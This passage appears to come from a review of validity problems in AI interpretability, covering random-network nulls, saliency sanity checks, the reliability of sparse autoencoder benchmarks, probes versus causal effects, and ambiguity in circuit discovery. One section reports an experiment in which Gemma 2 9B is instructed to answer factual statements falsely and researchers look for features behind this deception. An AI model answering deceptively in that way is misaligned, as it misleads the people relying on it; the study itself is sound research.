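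An older control for probes randomises the task and leaves the network unchanged. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that every "dog" might carry tag 12, and trained a probe to predict the tags. The network could not have learned tags invented after its training, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them during its own. Hewitt and Liang proposed judging a probe by its *selectivity*, which is its accuracy on the real task, such as predicting parts of speech, minus its accuracy on the random tags. A large, flexible probe may do well on both, in which case its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

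### Saliency maps after the weights are gone

Some popular saliency methods depend very little on the network they are supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, block by block, starting at the output. After each step, they recomputed the saliency map for the same picture. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change.

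Maps made from plain gradients changed when the network's weights were randomized, as did those from GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. This method sets negative values to zero as it carries the gradient back through the network, which gives cleaner-looking pictures. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network.

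With two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The bird's outline remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, because both methods multiply a gradient by the input image. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have mistaken the randomized network's map for the original's. The signs of the values, however, had changed. The rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the correlation between their absolute values stayed higher.

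In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had mattered to the label.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether a language model can explain its features. One model describes each feature, and a model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active. Accurate predictions seem to indicate that the autoencoder has found concepts the network uses.

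Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. One version had the weights from before training. In another, they replaced all weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and in a third they did the same but kept the embeddings. As a control, they also gave the trained network fresh noise for each token instead of a consistent embedding.

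For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The differences were clearer in the smallest models. That fits an earlier finding by researchers at Anthropic that such scores could distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

The features differed more than the scores did. In the randomised networks, most features responded to one token or a few. One feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explaining model described it as nouns for entities "possessing or having authority over something", which sounds like an abstract concept but is wrong. Other features, such as one that responded to the word "papers", were so simple that their descriptions were accurate.

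Heap and colleagues quantified this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some features that responded to many different tokens still had accurate descriptions. In the randomised networks, features did not become more complex with depth. The evidence therefore counts against using the average explanation score as a sign that a network has learned concepts. It doesn't show that SAEs find only trivial features in trained networks, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge.

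### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstructed activation. They fixed the decoder at random values in one baseline and the encoder in another. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

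They compared these baselines with ordinary SAEs on several tests. *Explained variance* is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. In *sparse probing*, a classifier uses the single most useful feature to detect a concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing scores 0.5. *Causal editing* tests whether changing feature values can change one fact in the model's output but not a related one, for example placing Paris in Japan while Parisians still speak French. The table gives average scores for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

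| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but their main comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each test. No single baseline in the table matches the trained SAE in all three columns. Across three model layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

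The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because training can still change its directions substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of about 0.6 with another direction that training favours, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder is the cleaner null, and its causal-editing score is much lower than the trained SAE's.

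These objections weaken the probing result less. An SAE with random, fixed feature directions came within 0.03 of the trained one, and the difference was not significant over three training runs. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary. When a test picks the best of 73,728 features, at least one is likely to track the concept even if no feature was trained to track it.

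Their layer 19 comparison fails in another way. Trained SAEs scored 0.51 on causal editing, and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. We can therefore learn little about either trained or random SAEs from their similar scores at that level.

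### A random network is not empty

The dead salmon's active voxels came from noise, and a second scan would probably have shown different ones. The sentiment probe on the untrained BERT, by contrast, works on new sentences, because a random network receives structured input and passes much of that structure on.

Heap and colleagues give a simple derivation. Suppose that an input x combines a few active features z out of many, so that x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are the features' directions and ε is noise. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives

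Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The same few features are active in the result, and only their directions have changed. An SAE that recovers those features from a random layer has described its input correctly. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can make their outputs sparser than their inputs. They leave open which effect explains their results.

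A similar objection applies to the saliency tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. Maps of a trained network and a random one may both reasonably highlight it, so similar maps don't necessarily mean the method is flawed. They built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network would differ from a random network's. In one, each image placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. By this test, the method does respond to what a network has learned, at least on tasks where the maps should differ.

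Whether a finding on a random network counts as false therefore depends on the claim. A layer's activations in a random BERT may carry information about sentiment, but it would be false to say that this BERT learned to represent sentiment. The probe's accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether a model learned the representation.

### Choosing a null

Since the claim decides what counts as a false positive, it should also decide what to randomise.

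| What the researcher changes | What a better score for the original indicates |
|---|---|
| All weights, including the embeddings | Training contributed to the finding somewhere in the network |
| All weights except the embeddings | The layers added something to what the embeddings held |
| The weights of one block | That block contributed |
| The labels, shuffled among the examples | The activations are related to the labels at all |
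| The network, replaced by an earlier checkpoint | The finding developed later in training |

The untrained BERT would pass a test with shuffled labels, because its activations are related to sentiment. That test would have exposed the false positive in the salmon, but it cannot support a claim about learning. The Pythia geography result illustrates the difference between the first two rows of the table. If the researchers had also randomised the embeddings, the last layer's lead would have included all the information about places in the trained embeddings. For a claim about fine-tuning, the natural null is the checkpoint from just before fine-tuning, since a fully random network would also lack what the model learned in its original training.

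The choice of randomisation also affects what a comparison can show. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, networks with their weights from before training resembled the trained networks less than networks with random weights of matching size did. They suspect that the overall scale of the weights was responsible. If so, a method could pass a comparison with untrained networks by detecting scale alone. Some randomisations cannot reveal a problem with a given method. Rotating all activations at random, another option in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, would undermine a claim about individual neurons, but an ordinary linear probe would score the same because it can rotate its weights to match.

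### What passing establishes

A claim about what a network has learned has to pass a test against a suitable null. If a method produces the same reading just as often in networks that have learned nothing, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reading is no evidence for the claim.

Saliency maps that change when a model's weights are randomised do not necessarily explain the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces a new design of image classifier, reports that the classifier's saliency maps changed greatly under this test, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But a program that used a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and printed the resulting noise as a map would also pass, because changing any weight would change the whole map, even though its maps would explain nothing.

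Real methods could pass for a similar reason. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network's function less smooth, which would add noise to its gradients. A gradient map might then change because it is noisier, whether or not the original was accurate. Yona and Greenfeld found that plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on their custom tasks, and concluded that the test may be too weak to help choose between methods.

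Similarly, a probe that beats its null does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Pythia's final layers exceeded the randomised ones by 25 standard deviations, so the trained layers preserve or build some map of the world. To show that Pythia uses this map to answer a question about distance, a researcher would still have to alter the coordinates inside the network and see whether the answer changed.

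## Do repeated measurements agree?

Comparing a trained network with a randomised one reveals little if the method would give different readings on a second run. Patchscopes, for example, became more accurate when Li and colleagues changed only how they scheduled its jobs. Such variation limits validity because readings that change for reasons unrelated to the target model cannot closely track its properties.

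### How noise limits a correlation

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of this limit in 1904. Suppose that every reading is the sum of a stable part and a random error. Reliability is then the share of the variance that comes from the stable part. A random error in one measure is unrelated to anything in a second measure, so it adds spread without adding to what the two have in common, and the correlation between them shrinks:

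observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the SAE features with the best explanations are also the best for steering a model's behaviour. If the explanation score has a reliability of 0.5 and the measure of steering has a reliability of 0.8, even a perfect relationship will appear as a correlation of √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63. A true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.38, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that explanation quality is only weakly related to steering. Averaging two independent explanation scores raises their reliability from 0.5 to 0.67, and the highest correlation the researcher can expect rises from 0.63 to 0.73. This calculation assumes that the errors in the explanation and steering scores are unrelated. If the same language model produced both, shared errors could raise the observed correlation.

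Researchers often estimate reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the variance between the measured objects divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between repeated readings of the same object. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends the ICC over the ordinary correlation between two runs because the ICC also reflects systematic error. If every score is 0.2 higher in the second run, the ICC falls but the ordinary correlation does not change.

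### Grading explanations with language models

Heap and colleagues obtained their explanation scores for random transformers with a procedure called automated interpretability. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied how repeatable such scores are in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. In their basic set-up, they run 10,000 short texts through the target model and the SAE and select the ten on which a feature is most active. An explainer model reads these texts and the activation strengths, then writes one or two sentences about what the texts have in common. A scorer model receives this description, but not the activations, and predicts how the feature will respond to a set of test texts. A program then compares the predictions with the real activations.

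Several methods make that comparison. In *simulation*, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. In *detection*, the scorer tries to tell texts that activate the feature from random texts that do not, and guessing scores 0.5. In *fuzzing*, the scorer sees a text with particular words marked and judges whether they fit the description. In *purity*, the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the concept, and the score measures whether the feature is most active on highly rated texts.

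Van der Ben and colleagues applied all four to about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one choice at a time. The table gives the ICC for Pythia. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between features. By the convention they follow, an ICC below 0.5 is poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
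| Random draw of example texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

When only the sample of example texts changed, differences between features accounted for almost none of the variance in simulation and purity scores, and for 18% of the variance in detection scores. Detection therefore had a reliability of 0.18, so its scores could not correlate above about 0.42 (√0.18) with another property of the feature, even if that property were measured perfectly.

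For one feature, five draws produced nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The variation in scores must therefore have come from the test. A researcher who compared only the descriptions would have thought the procedure was stable.

Some of the instability affected all features at once. The average simulation score over about 240 Pythia features was 0.52 on one draw and −0.12 on another. Independent errors would nearly cancel when averaged over so many features, so something common to the whole draw must have moved the scores. A common shift alone would not change the features' ranking, but the rankings were unstable too. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

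These results look somewhat worse than they are, for two reasons. Detection scores on these draws were all close to 0.62, and when objects barely differ, even small errors produce a low ICC. A low ICC across corpora may also reflect a real property of the feature, since a feature that responds to programming code should score differently on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues reply that simulation was also unstable between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text.

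They also compared three SAE designs. When they divided the variance among the design and the four pipeline choices, leaving out differences between features, the design never accounted for more than 15%. They conclude that a difference in scores between two papers may reflect their pipelines more than their SAEs. This is a fair concern when the papers used different corpora or explainers. It matters less for comparisons within one pipeline, because errors specific to single features largely cancel in an average over hundreds of features.

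### Which benchmarks can rank autoencoders?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined such averages. The audit covered six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs:

- *Sparse probing* checks whether a few features suffice to detect a concept.
- *Sae-probes* does the same with 113 datasets instead of five.
- *RAVEL* changes one fact in the model's output and checks that related facts stay the same.
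- *Automated interpretability* scores the descriptions of 1,000 random features.
- *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is a man, then deletes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) deletes the features tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether a probe for that class suffers more than probes for other classes.

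Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 3.93 × s for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Chanin then trained four SAEs with deliberately different designs and scored them at 28 points during training. The signal-to-noise ratio in the table is the spread between these SAEs' scores divided by the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next.

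| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 | 5.4–6.6 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 | 4.2 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.706 | 0.004 | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | 1.8 |
| SCR, ten features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 | 3.5–3.9 |
| TPP, ten features deleted | 0.025 | 0.04 | 1.1–1.6 |

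The automated interpretability score for a whole SAE varied by only 0.5% between runs. This result and the previous study's can both hold, because the two audits measured different things. An average over 1,000 features can be steady even when each feature's score is close to useless. The same procedure may therefore be good enough to compare SAEs but still be a poor way to choose which feature to study.

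Developers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than Chanin's first four. Chanin therefore trained four variants of one design, differing in a single setting, with three training seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores showed a clear difference between the variants. Four of these were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the other three were two versions of sae-probes and RAVEL's disentanglement score. For sparse probing with one feature, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%. A different variant scored highest with each seed, so if a developer had trained each variant only once, the apparent best variant would have depended on the seed.

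Chanin tested whether a high score means a better SAE by training 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Sparse probing scores with 16 features tended to rise with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.87 for concepts the SAE could be expected to cover. For TPP at its standard setting of ten deleted features, the correlation was about zero. For SCR, it was 0.65 at the same setting but −0.64 with 500 deleted features, where better SAEs tended to score lower. Even at the standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than an ideal one built from the true features.

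Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP, and rates sae-probes as the most reliable of the six. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so the synthetic test could not include them. The case for using them depends on their repeatability and their improvement during training.

### Training the autoencoder again

An SAE is part of the measuring instrument, and its training starts from random numbers. Repeating an evaluation with the same SAE doesn't test how much this randomness matters. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features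 the model actually uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more detailed and somewhat more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features were far from this average. Many reappeared in nearly every other SAE, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The 75% is hard to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes.

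The unstable features mattered less to the model, and removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. They often responded to surface details such as fragments of words. They were not pure noise, though, because the unstable features of different runs spanned similar regions of activation space. Different runs can describe the same region with different features, so a claim that GPT-2 has one particular feature could fail to replicate even if a claim about the region containing it replicates.

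The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of the features closely matched the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these sizes, so good reconstruction is little evidence that the features have stopped changing. Even with 500 million tokens, the share of matching features would probably not reach 100%, since a new seed alone changes some features.

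Researchers can also repeat a reading on a single trained SAE by rewording the text. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. It studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features for each activation. As the SAEs got larger and k increased, this rate fell from 65% to 58.5% for rare features but stayed above 95% for common ones. Raising k was the main cause of the drop, although it also improved reconstruction. Many rare features scored just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording could push them below it. Some of these features may represent the wording itself, in which case they should turn off when the text is paraphrased.

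### Rating methods against scientific standards

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability could be used to evaluate models if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They call a claim reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and under small disturbances. They rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards.

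| Method | Falsifiability | Reproducibility | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Researchers can test claims based on SAEs by changing a feature and observing the output. But the effects vary between inputs, and several features may influence the same behaviour. Lee and colleagues argue that SAEs are not reproducible because their features depend on the training data. For example, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat transcripts, did not carry over to web text. They also cite Paulo and Belrose in support, but that paper's main result is about changing the random seed while keeping the data the same.

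Concept bottleneck models are networks that base their predictions on concepts that experts have chosen and labelled. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the prediction improves, so claims about the concept are falsifiable, but the concepts transfer poorly to other tasks. Attention heat maps fail because they mostly redescribe behaviour without yielding falsifiable predictions.

Lee and colleagues give no argument for the "Yes" in the probing row. It may be there because a simple linear probe normally has a single best fit, so a second run on the same examples gives nearly the same weights. A second team using its own examples and labels could still get a different probe. The "No" for SAEs is also too coarse, because many of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment reappeared in almost every run.

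### Repeating the same error

The "true" correlation in Spearman's formula is between the averages that two instruments would give after endless repetition. The formula does not require either average to be close to the property the researcher claims to measure, so a biased instrument can have a reliability of 1.

Scores on TPP with 500 deleted features varied by only 2.8% when Chanin repeated the evaluation, and the same variant scored best with all three training seeds. But the scores fell as the SAEs trained, so a developer who relied on them would have preferred SAEs with less training.

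Reliable evaluations can also miss a fault completely. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working SAE so that each feature was paired with another feature's direction. Sae-probes uses only the encoder, so the original and damaged SAEs both scored 0.881, with no visible variation over three runs. The score on RAVEL, which also uses the decoder, dropped from 0.70 to 0.29.

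## Does the reading measure what the claim says it measures?

A probe can give the same score on every run, and do much better on a trained network than on a randomised one, without supporting the researcher's claim. The score may show that an activation contains information about truth, while the claim is that the model uses this information when it answers. This is a mismatch between estimand and claim, one of four failures that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes. Another is non-identifiability, where a circuit may reproduce a behaviour perfectly, but other circuits do so too, and the researcher cannot yet say which of them is responsible.

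### Information that a network holds but does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and combines them into an output y:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

A probe that predicts x from h₁ would be right every time. But h₁ has a weight of zero in the output, so overwriting it doesn't change the output, which depends on the copy of x in h₃. The probe's perfect accuracy shows that the hidden layer contains x, but it doesn't show whether the network uses h₁.

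In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested whether language models use the information that a probe finds. Their method, amnesic probing, removes that information and measures how the model's behaviour changes. They found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied the distinction to the parts of a single probe. They showed Gemma 2 9B factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. Their probe was one direction w in the layer 20 activations, and it separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Since an SAE rebuilds an activation h from feature directions dᵢ with strengths fᵢ, the probe's score is roughly

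w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ).

A large |w·dᵢ| means the probe's direction is closely aligned with feature i. Tiwari and colleagues ranked all 16,384 features by this alignment, and again by gradient, which is how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

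They then removed 16 features at a time from the activations and recorded how many answers changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting alignment and strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
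| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many of the model's answers. A researcher who described the most aligned features as the model's basis for answering would mostly be describing what moves the probe's score.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model uses at least part of what the probe decodes. The features in the top row did almost as well, and the researchers chose them without any information about the model's answers. The mistake was to rank features by the probe's weights while ignoring how strongly each feature was active. The contrast between features high in both rankings and those high only in the probe's ranking also shrank (to 12.2% against 8.5%)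 when the researchers built the rankings on half the statements and tested on the rest.

Tiwari and colleagues did not find the features that make Gemma deceive. In one run, removing features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The removal pushed the model towards saying "False", whether or not that was correct. They also note that they studied one model, one layer and one task.

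### Why observation cannot settle what an intervention will do

Researchers often select SAE features by how their activity varies with a behaviour, then use them to change that behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the evidence used to select a feature does not generally determine how changing the feature will affect the behaviour.

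In the three-value network, h₁ and h₃ are equal on every natural input, so the rules y = h₁ and y = h₃ fit all observed activations and outputs equally well. But they predict different outputs when someone overwrites h₁ alone. More natural inputs would not help distinguish the rules, because the two values never differ on them. Guo and colleagues use almost the same example, in which a linear probe predicts that raising one value by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is zero.

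Someone with access to the weights can do better. If an intervention changes the activation H by Δ(H), its effect on the output F is approximately

α = E[Δ(H)·∇F(H)],

where ∇F is the gradient and E is the average over prompts. Computing α takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared it with the change that a linear probe implies, using GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and subtracting. When they pushed activations slightly along a feature's direction, α predicted the effect almost exactly. The probe's coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large.

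Guo and colleagues also removed single features and checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change. Gradients were right in 91–97% of cases and probes in 17–35%. The probes did worse than a coin flip partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. Each probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there, even if removing the feature at earlier tokens had an effect. In three of the four models, this problem affected about a third of the selected features. The result is a fair warning about the common practice of reading only the last token, but a probe that read every position would have missed fewer effects.

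Gradients describe the effects of small changes and can be inaccurate for large ones. When the researchers raised a feature to five times its highest observed activity, the gradient-based prediction was off by more than half in most cases. A claim about a large intervention therefore needs a test of that intervention.

### How ablation and patching can mislead

*Ablation* tests whether a model uses a component by removing the component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average. Activation patching instead replaces the component's output with its value from another run. To find which components retrieve a landmark's location, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores one component's activation, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably carries information about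 the landmark's location.

A component can matter even if removing it has little effect, because other components may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled an attention layer in the language model Chinchilla 7B, another attention layer compensated by having a larger effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda observed such compensation in several families of models when they removed individual attention heads. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, and it sometimes exceeded the effect lost. One cause is the final normalisation step, which rescales the activation. If removing a head makes the activation smaller, this step amplifies everything that remains.

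"Repair" may be the wrong word for some of these cases. Suppose head A raises the score of the right answer by 3, and head B responds to A by lowering it by 1. Removing A also stops B from lowering the score, so the total falls by 2 instead of 3, which looks as if another component had compensated for the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds that such opposition is already present in the intact model. It also treats an ablation as a dose whose size depends on the replacement value, so setting a component to zero and setting it to its average can be quite different experiments. Whether the cause is repair or opposition, a small effect is weak evidence that a component does nothing.

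Patching can also produce the opposite error. In the network above, h₂ is always 0 on natural inputs, but it would affect the output if anything changed it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction *dormant*, and they call h₁ *disconnected*. Suppose that the current input is 2, so h = (2, 0, 2), and a researcher patches from an input of 6, where h = (6, 0, 6). Patching h₁ alone leaves the output at 2, and so does patching h₂ alone, since it is 0 in both runs. But a researcher can also patch along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂, which replaces only the sum of the two values and keeps their difference. The sum becomes 6 and the difference remains 2, which gives

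h = (4, 2, 2), y = 2·2 + 2 = 6.

The patch transfers the difference in h₁ into h₂, which activates a pathway that the network otherwise never uses. The output is now exactly what it would have been for the other input, but this match does not show that the patch acts where the network stores x.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small on *indirect object identification*, the task of completing sentences like "Mary and John met for lunch, and John passed the salt to" with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that mention the two names in opposite orders. Replacing the entire hidden activation of one multilayer perceptron strengthened the preference for the right name by 8%. But patching a single direction within that activation, found by an optimiser, weakened the preference by 47%. Removing the disconnected part of the direction, which should make no difference if the mechanism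 is real, shrank the effect to 13.5%.

A part that has a much larger effect than the whole is a warning sign, and so is an effect that depends on a disconnected part. Both checks are easy to run. Makelov and colleagues found another direction, in the running total to which every layer adds its output, that did much better on both. Patching it changed the model's answer in 75% of cases, against 4% for the illusory direction. Earlier work on the task had located the signal about the order of the names in the same place.

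### Two circuits for one function

Even an intervention with a real effect may not single out one explanation. For example, a network with four hidden units, p, q, r and s, can compute *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1. The network outputs 1 if p − 2q + r + s is greater than 0.5.

| a, b | p = max(0, a + b) | q = max(0, a + b − 1) | r = max(0, a − b) | s = max(0, b − a) | p − 2q + r + s |
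|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we delete r and s, the total becomes 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the output is still correct. The remaining circuit computes "at least one input is 1, but not both". If we delete p and q instead, the total is the same, but the circuit computes "a without b, or b without a". These algorithms have different intermediate steps, and two researchers could each report a different one with a perfect score. Six of the 16 possible subsets of the four units compute XOR without error. Choosing the smallest subset does not identify a single algorithm, because the p and q circuit and the r and s circuit both have two units.

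Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) carried out this kind of search on trained networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units. The researchers listed every possible circuit in it, ran each as a separate network, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each unit's activations as the output of a logic gate, consistent with how they read the units feeding into it. The 85 circuits averaged 536 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

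Some researchers work in the opposite order, starting with an algorithm and looking for the units that carry it out. Méloux and colleagues looked for two XOR algorithms in the same network and found perfect matches for both, 159 in all.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the ambiguity, up to about four functions, possibly because it left fewer spare units.

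These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The researchers treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, so many of the 45,500 explanations may differ only slightly. In the XOR table, for example, p, q and r form a third perfect circuit, which is the first plus an unnecessary unit. The networks are also tiny. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. They acknowledge that large language models might be different, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

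### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

The approach that starts with an algorithm has a formal basis called *causal abstraction*. Suppose an algorithm for completing the sentence about Mary and John has an intermediate variable that records the order of the names. If some part of the network's activation plays the role of this variable, then replacing that part with its value from another sentence should change the network's answer exactly as the same replacement of the variable would change the algorithm's answer. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such replacements after which the two answers match.

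The variable may not correspond to any set of neurons, so researchers train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They then replace some coordinates and convert the result back to the original ones. Most work uses linear maps that only rotate or reflect the activation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map from activations to an algorithm's variables is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer's activation still determines the whole input and that some activation exists for every output. The first assumption explains why the result is possible, because if an activation preserves the input,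 a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variables from it, whether or not the network computes them.

The proof shows only that a perfect map exists, and such a map might be extremely overfitted. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and tested them on new examples. On a task comparing two pairs of vectors, the maps reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. On the task with the names, they reached 100% on Pythia language models with random weights. The two smallest Pythia models never learn this task, but maps also matched the algorithm to them, although less accurately after the models were trained than before.

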